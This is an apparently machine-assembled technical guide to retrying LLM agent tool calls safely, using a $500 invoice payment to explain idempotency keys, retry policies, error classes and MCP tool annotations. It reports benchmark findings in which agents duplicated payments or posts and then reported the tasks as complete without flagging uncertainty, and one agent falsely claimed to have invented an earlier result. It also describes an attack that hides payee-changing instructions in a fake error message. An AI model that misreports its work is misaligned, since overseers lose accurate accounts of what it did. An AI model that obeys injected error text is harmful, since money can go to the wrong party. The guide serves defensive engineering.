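# Retrying agent tool calls safely: retry policy, idempotency keys and approval validity in trusted code

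## What happens when an agent's tool call fails

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and ordinary software carries them out. The software acts through tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a database, sending an email, starting a deployment or paying a bill. Many tools act on a service that another company runs, so the request crosses a network, which can lose messages. If the reply is lost, the agent can't tell whether the action took effect. If it was paying a bill, retrying might pay the bill twice, but giving up might leave it unpaid. Safe retrying is the set of techniques that let a system try again without the risk of repeating an action that already took effect. Most of them come from payment systems and message queues, where engineers faced the same problem long before language-model agents existed.

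In the example used from here on, a company owes a supplier $500 on invoice 1042, and an agent has to make that payment exactly once.

### The path of one payment

The model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out a contract in which the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. Several more pieces of software lie between the model's text and the supplier's bank account.

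Given the instruction to pay invoice 1042, the model writes a tool call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a format in which each call has a tool name, an input and an id. Here the name might be `create_payment`, and the input might contain the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number. The harness is the program that runs the model in a loop, executes its tool calls and returns the results to it. It reads the call and passes the input to a tool wrapper, a function that checks the input and turns it into the request the payment service expects. A network client, usually a third-party library, opens a connection, sends the request and starts a timer. The payment service then debits the company, credits the supplier, records the payment and replies with the payment's number.

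The reply travels back the same way. The client stops its timer, the wrapper reduces the reply to a short result, and the harness adds that result to the conversation with the call's id, which matches it to the call. In Anthropic's interface, the result is added as a new message. The model then reports that the payment went through. The wrapper has done very little in this fault-free run, but it is the natural place for what the following sections call trusted code, the deterministic layer between the model and the service. Nothing the model writes can change that layer's rules or stored state.

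Birrell and Nelson described this arrangement in 1984 in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls*, for programs that call a procedure on another machine. They also counted five pieces: the user's program, a stub that packs the arguments, a communications package, a stub that unpacks the arguments at the other end, and the server. They wanted a remote call to behave as much like a local one as possible. They reported that the main difference programmers noticed was the exception their system raised when communication failed.

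### When the reply does not come

Suppose the client waits 30 seconds for a reply from the payment service, gets none, and raises a timeout error. The wrapper passes the error up, and a message that the payment timed out appears in the conversation. The agent can't tell from this message whether the $500 payment has gone through.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox of six simulated services to study such failures, and distinguishes five states that the world may be in after a request. Applied to invoice 1042, they look like this:

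| State | What has happened | What the caller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Never executed | The request went astray, or the service failed before acting. No money has moved. | Timeout or server error |
| Executed, reply lost | The supplier has the $500. Only the reply went missing. | Timeout or server error |
| Still in flight | The request is waiting somewhere, and the $500 will move after the caller has stopped waiting. | Timeout |
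| Partly executed | Invoice 1042 was one line in a batch, and the service paid only some of the lines. | Usually a timeout, sometimes a success |
| Executed twice | The service received the request twice and acted both times. The supplier has $1,000. | Success |

A late commit is a request that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting. In Li's sandbox, late commits take effect 90 seconds after sending or, in a harsher version, between 40 seconds and two hours after. These delays are simulator settings, not measurements from real payment services, so the sandbox shows what a late commit does but not how common it is.

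An invoice payment can be partly executed because it often takes more than one write. For example, it may need a transfer at the bank and then an entry in the company's own books, and one can succeed without the other. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) point out in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that a service may return HTTP 200, the standard success code, even when it has only partly executed a request.

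The double payment in the last row comes from redelivery, in which the transport delivers one request to the service twice. *Handling duplicate messages using the Idempotent consumer pattern* (2020) explains how this happens with a message broker, a program that stores messages and passes them on. The receiving program updates its database and then crashes before it acknowledges the message. The broker received no acknowledgement, so it delivers the message again and the update runs a second time. No error occurs on the caller's side, so nothing there reacts.

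The caller gets the same timeout in the first three rows because its own client produces the error when a timer reaches its limit. The service plays no part in producing the error, so the error cannot show what the service did. Li formalizes this by calling two states *s* and *s′* observation-equivalent for a response *o* if P(*o* | *s*) = P(*o* | *s′*) and every read that the caller makes before the effect becomes visible returns the same result in both. The second condition matters when the caller uses a read-back, a read-only query that checks whether the payment exists. A read-back can find a payment that has already gone through, but while the request is still in flight it returns nothing, just as it would if the request had never arrived.

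Li also checked that the sandbox didn't reveal whether the timed-out write had taken effect. The agents' first action was the same in 87% of pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether the write had taken effect, compared with 82% for two separate runs of the same world.

A server error such as HTTP 500 comes from the service, but it still may not show whether the service executed the request. In the sandbox, the service can return a 500 either without executing the request or after executing it, and the two responses are byte-for-byte identical. An outcome is ambiguous when the caller cannot tell after a timeout or error whether the effect happened.

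The right response depends on what happened to the payment. If it never ran, the agent should send it again. If the supplier already has the money, the agent should do nothing. If the request is still in flight, a new one produces a second payment, even if a read-back a moment earlier found none. Mansoor and colleagues trace the usual mistake to agent frameworks' typical assumption that every tool is atomic, meaning that its response faithfully encodes what the call changed. In symbols, *r* ≡ (S → S′), where S is the state of the world before the call, S′ is the state after it and *r* is the response. After a timeout, *r* is an error, but S′ may well contain a payment, in which case a retry that looks like a correction duplicates the payment.

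### At most once, at least once, exactly once

A caller that cannot tell these states apart still needs a rule for whether to resend the request. Under at-most-once, the caller sends the request only once, which avoids a second payment, but the supplier may get nothing. Under at-least-once, the caller repeats the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so the supplier gets paid, perhaps more than once. The documentation of Ably, a messaging company, describes the same dilemma for a sender that gets no reply, which must either risk losing the message or accept duplicates. Invoice 1042 needs exactly-once, which the caller cannot guarantee just by choosing how often to send the request.

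Exactly-once success means that the task is complete and no effect occurred more often than the task required, even if someone later undid it. For example, a duplicate $500 payment to a supplier counts as a failure even if the supplier returns it the next morning.

Some products advertise an exactly-once guarantee, but it may apply only within the product itself. *Handling duplicate messages using the Idempotent consumer pattern* notes that the guarantee in Apache Kafka, a widely used broker, covers only Kafka messaging. Brooker (2014) suspected that no general solution exists for every kind of side effect, and recommended idempotence as the simplest thing that works in practice. An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. For example, setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending $500 is not, because each repeat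 sends another $500. According to MDN's *Idempotent*, a client can safely repeat an HTTP PUT or DELETE request, but POST, the usual method for creating a payment, has no such guarantee.

The service's records show that a $500 payment took effect, but not whether another $500 order to the same supplier is a repeat or a new purchase. The caller has that information but no record of whether the first request took effect. Making a payment idempotent therefore needs information from both, so engineers put the remedy in the interface between them.

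In Birrell and Nelson's version, every call packet carried an identifier made up of the calling machine, the calling process and a sequence number that only went up. The receiving machine kept a table with the latest number from each caller, and discarded any packet whose number was not higher. The communications package could then resend a packet until an acknowledgement came, without running the procedure twice. If the call returned, the procedure had run exactly once, but if it raised an exception, the caller did not know whether the procedure had run once or not at all. The receiving machine could drop an idle caller's entry from the table after about five minutes, when a resent packet was unlikely to arrive.

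Payment services now apply the same principle to each payment. An operation is one intended effect, such as paying invoice 1042, however many times the request is sent. Each time the request is sent counts as one attempt. An idempotency key is an identifier sent with every attempt at the same operation, so that the service can recognise repeats and perform the operation only once.

The level at which a call is retried matters because the 1984 identifier covered only copies that the communications package made. If a program caught the exception and made the call again, the call got the next sequence number, so the receiving machine treated it as new.

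### Four places where a retry can start

Many programs in an agent, above the network, might repeat a call. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, lists four sources of retries, each typically built without regard to the others.

The network client may silently resend a request. HTTP's rules forbid this for requests that are not idempotent, unless the client can tell that a repeat is harmless or that the original never took effect. In *Retrying HTTP Requests*, a draft that has since expired, Nottingham (2016) found that browsers and proxies did not apply this rule consistently, and concluded that web applications cannot rely on it. Silent retries can have a large effect on agents. When Li wrapped the tools to mimic common client defaults, with up to three silent retries after a timeout or server error, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%.

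The harness may run a tool again after it returns an error. There may also be a workflow engine above the harness, which runs a longer job as a series of steps and repeats any step that fails, even if that step is the whole agent. The model may also call the tool again once the error message is in its conversation. According to tianpan.co, no infrastructure setting controls the model's retries, because a retry is just the next thing the model writes.

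These retries multiply. If a client sends each request up to three times, a harness runs a failing tool twice, a model calls it twice and an engine runs a failing step twice, one instruction to pay invoice 1042 can put 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 requests on the network. The post describes a customer who received three refunds for a single return after the refund tool had timed out twice. It gives no company or date, so the story is only an illustration, but it could happen with ordinary software.

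When the model retries, it writes a new request, whereas the client resends a stored request and the harness runs a stored tool call with the same arguments. The model's new call gets a new id, because each id in Anthropic's format belongs to one call. The model may also change the arguments, for example by writing "INV-1042" instead of "1042" or a different note to the supplier, or it may call a different tool. If the model supplies the idempotency key, that can change too. In Li's trials, one retry used the old key with "-retry1" added to the end. A workflow engine can also produce a rewritten request if it restarts a step that includes the model. Any of these requests may look like a new order to the service.

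The problem of duplicate requests predates agents. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) points out that when an application creates a duplicate during its own recovery, the communication system treats it as a new message, so only the application can suppress it. In one of the paper's examples, a person gets no response from a remote computer and logs in again. A model can do the same when a tool call gets no response, but it can act within seconds, with nobody watching, and its second request may not resemble its first.

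Each time a call fails, three decisions follow. The first is whether the request may be sent again. If it may, the second is whether to send it as another attempt at paying invoice 1042 or as a new payment. The third is whose authority covers the request, given that whoever approved the payment approved $500 only once.

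## What the model may decide after an error and what code must decide

The simplest design leaves all three decisions to the model. The harness adds the timeout error to the conversation. The model also has the instruction to pay invoice 1042, so it can reason about what probably happened and write the next step. This design needs no extra code and often works. It fails when the right decision depends on facts missing from the conversation, or when the model draws the wrong conclusion from the facts it has.

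### Facts missing from the conversation

Suppose the request to pay the $500 had an idempotency key and the client gave up after 30 seconds. Retrying with the same key is safe as long as the service still has a record of it. According to tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send*, the payment company Stripe keeps keys for 24 hours. An agent that resumes the task two days later could send the same key and still pay twice. The timeout message doesn't include the retention period or the time of the first request.

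A request sent without an idempotency key may still take effect after an error, depending on how long the service can hold it before acting. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The model also can't see how many times the client has already sent the request. If the client sends each request up to three times and reports only the final error, the model's second attempt may be the fourth time the request is sent.

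tianpan.co concludes that the tool wrapper should handle all this, because every call passes through it and it runs the same way each time. Trusted code can store the key, the time of the first attempt and the number of attempts, and a developer can enter the retention period once. But trusted code has no better view of the network than the model has. After a timeout, it can't tell whether the $500 has moved either. Its advantage is that it keeps a record and applies the same rule to that record every time.

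Developers can help by writing some of the missing facts into the tool descriptions. The descriptions in Li's sandbox included each service's visibility lag, the time between an effect and a read-back showing it. When Li removed everything about lag and consistency, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%. But a general description can't include what has happened to a particular payment.

The conversation is a poor record of earlier calls, because a harness may shorten it and drop a result, and the model may misread a result that is still there. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents on 555 simulated business tasks such as refunds, bookings and payments. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, add loyalty points and log the transaction, and all four calls succeeded. The simulated customer then asked for timestamps and other details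 that the tools had not returned. Although no tool had returned an error, the agent replied that it had made up its earlier result. It later ran the whole sequence again, which created a second transaction and doubled the loyalty points. This single run doesn't show how often this happens, but trusted code with a stored record of the first payment could have blocked the second.

### How often models duplicate an action

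The best evidence on how models handle ambiguous outcomes comes from LIMBO, the sandbox that supplied the five states in the previous section. Its six simulated services cover social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployments. Li wrote twelve task templates for them, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team. In each faulted run, the sandbox applies one of twelve fault modes to one chosen request. These modes include lost replies, late commits, redelivery, half-finished batches, rate limits and outages. The fault depends only on the task, so every model faces the same one. Agents can also wait, ask a simulated human operator for help, or finish with a report that lists any operations they are unsure of. A ledger hidden from the agents records every effect. Li ran nine models from five companies in a simple loop.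 Some of the models also ran in Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Hermes, three harnesses that developers use in production. Altogether, the study has 25,930 runs.

After a lost reply, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had taken effect before trying again. The same models duplicated it in 56% of runs with a late commit and 74% of runs with redelivery. The table gives each model's duplicate rate and the share of all faulted runs that ended in exactly-once success.

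| Model | Duplicates where a read-back could settle the matter | Duplicates after late commits | Duplicates after redelivery | Exactly-once success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
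| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

The first column of figures combines lost replies, partly finished batches and server errors that arrive after the action took effect. GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its runs because of a usage limit, so Li left it out of the combined figures.

The redelivery column is almost the same for every model because redelivery causes no error for a model to act on. Only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent the duplicate.

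Late commits do test the model's judgement. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and published it again. The first request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as complete. In the same scenario, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for help, and the announcement appeared once. Astra's 25% is the best result in the late-commit column, but its 95% interval runs from 13% to 42%.

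All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using services with a documented visibility lag. They waited out the lag but timed it from the error, which was too early because the request had not yet taken effect. Agents that never repeated the request produced duplicates in 1% of 84 runs.

Every instruction in LIMBO ended by asking the agent to do each thing exactly once. Ordinary instructions such as "pay invoice 1042" don't include this reminder, so Li removed it and reran the tasks with six of the models. Where a read-back could show whether the action had taken effect, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the rise came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. After late commits, the rate across all six models rose from 58% to 71%. Developers who use ordinary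 instructions may therefore see somewhat more duplicates than the main results show.

The agents seldom disclosed duplicates in their reports. In 1,279 runs in the main model comparison, the agent caused at least one duplicate, and in 90% of those it reported the task as completed. In 80% it also left the list of uncertain operations empty. If this happened with invoice 1042, the supplier would have $1,000 and the person reading the report would have no reason to check for a second payment. Banerjee and colleagues found a similar gap between what agents reported and what they had done. For the four systems they examined, grading only the final reply would have overstated the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

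Agents showed no sign of taking more care with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%. Chance could explain the difference, but if agents had taken more care with irreversible actions, that rate should have been the lower of the two.

### Decisions that depend on wording

In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) tested what models do when the prompt contains all the missing facts. They gave each model one of four software tasks, such as creating an issue or a release, and told it that the original call had timed out and that a lookup had found nothing. They also told it that the lookup might be out of date, that the original request might still take effect, and that the service would ignore a repeat with the same key. The prompt included the original key, and the correct answer was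 to retry with it.

In three of the four versions, the prompt also contained a second key, which was useless for this request. Only the description of that key changed. Each version got 40 decisions from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol and Terra reused the right key every time, but Luna's answers varied greatly:

| Description of the useless key | Luna reused the valid key | Luna retried unsafely | Luna left the matter open |
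|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

Liu and colleagues then tried three new phrasings of each description. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions when the description contained "recovery key", and in 113 of 120 when the wording was neutral. Across both rounds, Luna made 48 unsafe retries, all with the useless key.

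The phrase "recovery key" is misleading and might fool a person too. Liu and colleagues chose the phrases themselves, used only four tasks, and ran the models with reasoning switched off. They intended the second key as a stress test, although a key from another operation could easily appear in a log that an agent reads. Still, the prompt contained all the facts, and one line made the difference between 10 correct answers and 39. A developer who replaces Sol with Luna could introduce this fault without changing anything else.

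In the second study, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 had to choose between retrying, stopping, waiting and leaving the matter unresolved. Liu and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the four options. Both models retried less often when "retry" came first in the list, by 17 to 27 percentage points. In one version of the prompt, GPT-5.4 retried in 58% of cases when "retry" came first and 85% when it came later. Most of the effect came from two of the four tasks. The prompt offered no idempotency key and did not explain what the lookup might miss, so Liu and colleagues make no claim about which retry rate is better. But the order of the options affected the models' choices even though it has no bearing on whether a supplier has already received a payment.

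Some changes of wording barely affect the duplicate rate. Li tried two paraphrases of LIMBO's system prompt, and the rates were 21% and 22%, compared with 22% for the original.

The developer can control the prompt, but someone else usually writes the error messages. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these messages, 949 included a recommended next step, and half of those steps depended on information about the caller that the server could not have. For example, a message might recommend a terminal command to an agent that has no terminal.

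Xu and Wu then tested how five OpenAI models responded to such messages. When a service rejected a call because of a rate limit and returned the message "Wait before retrying.", agents recovered in only 6% of runs. They had no clock, and most stopped, although the same call would have succeeded immediately. A message that named the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%. When a login had expired, agents recovered in 82% of runs if the message gave only the cause, but in 45% if it also gave a terminal command. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell the most, from 75% to 6%, even though it had a login tool that would have worked. The drop was smaller for the older models, so a newer model may not fix the problem.

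Models can retry too little after an error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that after a temporary error, five of six smaller open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. The response also depended on where in the conversation the error appeared. Handling a rate limit requires no judgement, so trusted code can wait and resend the request without showing the model the error.

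Error text may also be hostile. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes an attack in which a malicious tool returns a fake error containing instructions for the agent. For example, a fake error about invoice 1042 might include an instruction to pay a different account. Trusted code can't always detect a fake error, because a malicious service can also return a false status code. But trusted code can prevent error text from changing the payee, amount, idempotency key or number of attempts.

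### Where strong models need little help

The LIMBO results also suggest that when a read-back shows at once whether an action has taken effect, a strong model usually checks and acts correctly. When the request had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and produced a duplicate in 0.6%. Li estimated that the choice of model accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates for faults that a read-back could settle. For late commits and redelivery, the choice of model accounted for 8% and the service's interface for 81%.

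Li tested a wrapper that checks before it repeats a request and adds idempotency keys where the service accepts them. It made little difference to the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 reached exactly-once success in 77% of faulted runs with or without it, and GPT-6 Sol went from 79% to 76%. The weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash improved from 59% to 76%. The production harnesses also made little difference, with duplicate rates of 27% to 30%, compared with 26% for the simple loop. A team that runs a strong model against services with immediate, reliable read-backs would gain little from extra code on average.

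The agent gets the same timeout whether the reply was lost or the request is still in flight. A strong model does very well when the reply was lost, but often pays twice when the request is still in flight. An average over both cases is useful only if you know how common each one is, and LIMBO's mix of faults was an experimental choice. Even the lowest duplicate rate may be too high for payments. If 10,000 payments lost their replies, a rate of 0.5% would mean 50 double payments.

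A model's general ability is not a safe guide to how it will handle errors either. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks when no faults occurred, but when faults did occur, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. A model that declines to retry in a test of a single decision may also still repeat a payment a few steps into a longer task. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 calls of one single-decision test, whereas the model of that name in LIMBO produced duplicates in 65% of late-commit runs. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different tasks and settings.

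Moving the decision into code doesn't make it right. The client that silently retried every timeout in Li's experiment was ordinary code, and it did a lot of harm. The advantage of trusted code is that a developer can give it a correct rule, test it, and expect it to behave the same way with a different model. For a payment, that consistency matters more than a good average result, even when the model is excellent.

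### What the model should keep

Trusted code should decide whether to send a request again, with which key and under whose approval. The model still has much to do, including some work that would be hard to write as ordinary code.

The clearest case for letting the model decide is repairing rejected arguments. Suppose the model enters the amount as "500 dollars" and the payment service, which accepts only numbers, rejects the call before doing anything. The model can correct the amount itself. Xu and Wu found that agents recovered from between 79% and 99% of each type of mistake in their own calls, such as a wrong unit or a missing field, whatever the error message contained. Trusted code still has to compare the corrected call with the stored operation. Changing "500 dollars" to 500 leaves the payment the same, but changing it to 5,000, or changing the payee, makes it a different payment.

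The model can also suggest another method, such as a bank transfer if the payment service refuses the company's card. This is safe after a definite refusal, but after a timeout the card payment may have gone through, and the transfer could pay the bill twice. Trusted code should therefore link both tools to the same operation and block the transfer until it has established whether the card payment went through.

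A model is also suited to explaining the situation to the user. Banerjee and colleagues describe a run in which a customer asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to transfer $1,000 from an account that held $180. A validation tool returned a clear rejection, with insufficient funds as the reason. The agent explained this to the customer, who had meant $50, then validated and made the smaller transfer.

Even a clear refusal can lead to a loop. In another of their runs, Grok 4.6 only had to look up the status of an order. It asked the simulated customer for a PIN, which the task did not require, and the customer invented one. The agent called the authentication tool 18 times with that PIN, and each time the tool returned a 403 error, which means the service understood the request but refused it. The agent did look up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it kept asking for the PIN until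 the run reached its 600-second limit. The run was separate from the main comparison, and the simulated customer was partly responsible. Trusted code could have stopped the loop by limiting identical refused calls. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with such a limit. Its harness adds advice to the conversation after an error, but after three failed attempts to recover from the same error, it stops adding advice and lets the agent move on or ask the user.

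Asking for help is often the best thing a model can do when it can't tell whether an action succeeded. One of LIMBO's social media platforms has no way to list posts, so agents cannot check whether a post has appeared. The frontier models asked the operator for help in 87% of the runs where an action on that platform might have been duplicated, and their duplicate rate was 13%. Where the models could read back the state themselves, they usually relied on that instead of asking, and the duplicate rate was around 30% for actions without an idempotency key. LIMBO's operator always looks up the true state and answers within 15 simulated minutes. A real operator, such as an accounts clerk, may take longer and may be unable to find out whether a request is still in flight.

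The table sets out this division of labour for invoice 1042.

| State of the payment | What trusted code does | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Stores the payment number and blocks further payments of this invoice | Report that the supplier has the money |
| Rejected because of an argument | Names the field at fault and waits for a corrected call | Correct the field and call again |
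| Refused for lack of funds or permission | Schedules nothing | Explain the refusal, suggest another route, ask for help |
| Temporarily refused, with no effect | Waits and sends the request again if the retry policy allows | Continue with other work |
| Outcome unknown | Retries only if the retry policy allows, and blocks other routes | Report the payment as unconfirmed, ask for its state, ask for help |

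### The result that the model receives

Trusted code has to report this state to the model. The raw message "request timed out" is a poor way to do it, because it leaves the model to work out what happened and what to do next. A structured result, with fixed fields and a fixed set of values, is better. For the $500 payment, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "operation": "pay invoice 1042",
  "amount": "500.00 USD",
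  "state": "outcome_unknown",
  "explanation": "The payment service did not reply within 30 seconds. The supplier may or may not have the money.",
  "attempts_sent": 1,
  "retry": {
    "scheduled": true,
    "handled_by": "trusted_code",
    "next_attempt_in_seconds": 20
  },
  "allowed_next": [
    "get_operation_status",
    "ask_human",
    "report_payment_as_unconfirmed",
    "continue_other_work"
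  ],
  "blocked_until_resolved": [
    "any new payment for invoice 1042",
    "reporting invoice 1042 as paid"
  ]
}
```

This example assumes that the service accepts a key and that the retry policy allows another attempt. Otherwise `scheduled` would be false, and the explanation would include the reason.

The `state` field distinguishes an unknown outcome from a failure. Trusted code is well placed to set it because it can distinguish its own timeout from a rejection by the service. Woo and colleagues built software that infers the type of error from its text and adds a sentence of advice for the model. On a set of tasks with visible errors, this raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Results improved further when the client supplied the exact type of fault. The software added no advice to ambiguous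 errors because no single piece of advice suits them all. When a payment's outcome is unknown, the advice therefore has to come from the operation record.

The `allowed_next` field should list only actions this agent can take, given how the models in Xu and Wu's experiment responded to advice about a terminal they didn't have. In the example, `get_operation_status` and `ask_human` would be tools the agent has. The first returns the operation record, so the model can check on the payment any number of times without sending anything to the payment service.

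The result sent to the model leaves out the idempotency key, so the model can't copy it, alter it or confuse it with another. It also leaves out the payment service's own text. Trusted code writes the explanation from a template and logs the original message for the developers. If the service rejects an argument, trusted code can pass on the field's name and required type, which is usually enough for the model to correct the call.

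The explanation shouldn't promise more than trusted code can deliver. Li's wrapper notified the model that it would check before any identical retry, but the check could not detect a request in flight. GPT-6 Sol asked for help in only 3% of late-commit runs with the wrapper, compared with 12% without it. A message such as "the system will make sure this is paid only once" could have the same effect if the service accepts no idempotency key.

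The harness should add this result to the conversation and leave the failed call where it is. When Woo and colleagues replaced the failed exchange with a note, Meta's open Llama models had severe trouble stopping when they met an error they couldn't fix. Keeping the exchange and adding the note as a new message avoided this. They found that no single arrangement was best for every model, so developers should test the format with the model they use.

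The lists in the result are advice to the model, and trusted code has to enforce them. If the model calls `create_payment` for invoice 1042 while the outcome is unknown, the wrapper should send nothing and return the same result. The wrapper can't stop the model from writing that the invoice is paid, but the harness can print the stored state of each operation below the model's final report. The reader would then see "invoice 1042: $500, unconfirmed", whatever the model had written above.

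## Writing the retry policy

A retry policy sets which operations trusted code may retry, after which errors, how often and for how long. A developer can write one in four steps: sort the tools by what a repeated call would do, sort the errors by what they indicate about the failed attempt, choose an action for each combination, and set the timing.

### Sorting the tools

Five classes cover most tools.

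| Class | Example | Result of sending the request twice |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Look up an invoice | No effect |
| Naturally idempotent | Set an invoice's status to "paid" | The same status as before |
| Accepts a key | Create a payment at a service that recognises idempotency keys | One payment, as long as the service still has the key |
| No key, but can be read back | Start a deployment at a service that lists its runs | Two deployments, both visible in the list |
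| No key and no read-back | Publish a post on a platform that can't list posts | Two posts, which the caller can't detect |

A tool that fits both the third and fourth rows belongs in the third, because an idempotency key prevents a duplicate, while a read-back can only be used to check for one. The payment tool for invoice 1042 is in the third row.

One service can have tools in several classes. In LIMBO, the sandbox described earlier, creating a charge accepts a key, while refunding a charge is naturally idempotent. The class can also depend on an argument. LIMBO's `publish` tool posts to several social media platforms, only one of which accepts a key. Keys may also be rarer than a developer expects. Only two of the sandbox's eleven non-idempotent kinds of write accept one, and Li suspects that many real services support keys even less often.

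Retrying a naturally idempotent tool call can still overwrite someone else's change. Suppose an agent sets invoice 1042 to "paid", the request times out, and the agent retries successfully. A clerk then changes the status to "disputed". If the first request was delayed and arrives now, it changes the status back to "paid". A tool belongs in the naturally idempotent class only if nobody else is likely to change the same field in the meantime, or if the service rejects writes based on an out-of-date version of the record.

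A developer who is unsure of a tool's class should choose the lower row. If the tool is placed too low, a person sometimes has to answer an unnecessary question, but if it is placed too high, a retry can cause a second payment.

### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a server attach annotations to each tool, including two that are relevant to the classes above. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `idempotentHint` marks one that a client can safely call again with the same arguments. Both are false by default. According to a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a client might treat a tool with `idempotentHint: true` as "Safe to retry on failure".

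Tool annotations are only hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol post explains that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete your files. It adds that many servers ship without annotations, and advises developers to enforce safety guarantees with deterministic controls. An annotation can also be wrong by mistake, if the developer never considered what happens to a request that is still in flight.

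Even a correct annotation is too coarse for a retry policy. A payment tool that accepts an idempotency key is safe to repeat only with the same key, and a single true-or-false value can't express that condition. The standard annotations also don't indicate whether a read-back exists.

The operator (whoever runs the agent) therefore has to confirm each tool's class from the service's documentation, and preferably also by sending the same request twice in a test account and counting the payments. The confirmed class should go into the policy file, because a server can change its tool list at any time. Trusted code can automatically apply an annotation that makes the policy stricter, but a person should approve any change that makes it looser.

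MCP has no standard idempotency key either. A tool call in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, carries a tool name, arguments and some metadata. In March 2026, a draft pull request, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026), proposed an `idempotencyKey` parameter so that clients could retry after a timeout, but it is now closed. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no such parameter among the July changes. The charter of MCP's annotations group listed four proposals under discussion, on preflight checks, trust and sensitivity, general annotations and model preferences, and none has retries or keys in its title. Li argues for adding a standard key argument, a declared read-back for every write, and documented limits on visibility lag and time in flight. Until MCP has a standard key argument, a client can send a key only as an ordinary tool argument, and only where the server's developer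 has provided one.

The protocol's own request id can't identify a repeated call. When the connection carrying a response breaks, the July version requires the client to send the call again as a new request with a new id. The server may already have made the payment, and it can't recognise the repeat from the new id. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of that version also explains that any request can now go to any copy of the server, with no shared storage. A server that records recent calls only in its own memory could therefore miss a repeat that reaches another copy. Anyone using an MCP client library should check whether it automatically resends calls after a connection breaks.

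A client can also repeat a call when nothing has failed. If a tool needs more information, such as a confirmation, the server can return a request for it, and the client sends the original call again with the answer. TinyFish, a vendor newsletter, notes that this is a retry, and reports May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". Trusted code should record the resend under the same operation as the original call, and the server should request any missing information before it moves money.

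### Sorting the errors

HTTP status codes sort most errors into four classes.

| Class | Typical signs | Usual meaning for invoice 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected before execution | 400 (bad request), 401 (not logged in), 403 (not permitted) | No money moved, and the same request will fail again |
| Rate limit | 429 | No money moved, and the same request may work later |
| Temporary refusal | 503 | Usually no money moved, and the same request may work later |
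| Ambiguous | Timeout, 500, dropped connection | The $500 may have moved or may still move |

Retrying an error of the first class is a waste. *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) describes an agent that used up its budget on errors such as missing files and commands that failed every time.

Ordinary retry code often merges the other classes. One AWS code sample, for example, retries 429 and 504 (gateway timeout) errors in the same way. This is harmless for a lookup. For a payment, a 429 is safe to retry, but a 504 belongs with the ambiguous errors because the service may have made the payment after the gateway stopped waiting for it.

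If a service's documentation gives a code a different meaning from the usual one, the documentation takes precedence. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, its client libraries retry a 400 if the error code is `RequestTimeout`, but return a 400 with `ValidationException` to the caller at once. They check the error code first and use the HTTP status only if they don't recognise the error code, and trusted code should do the same.

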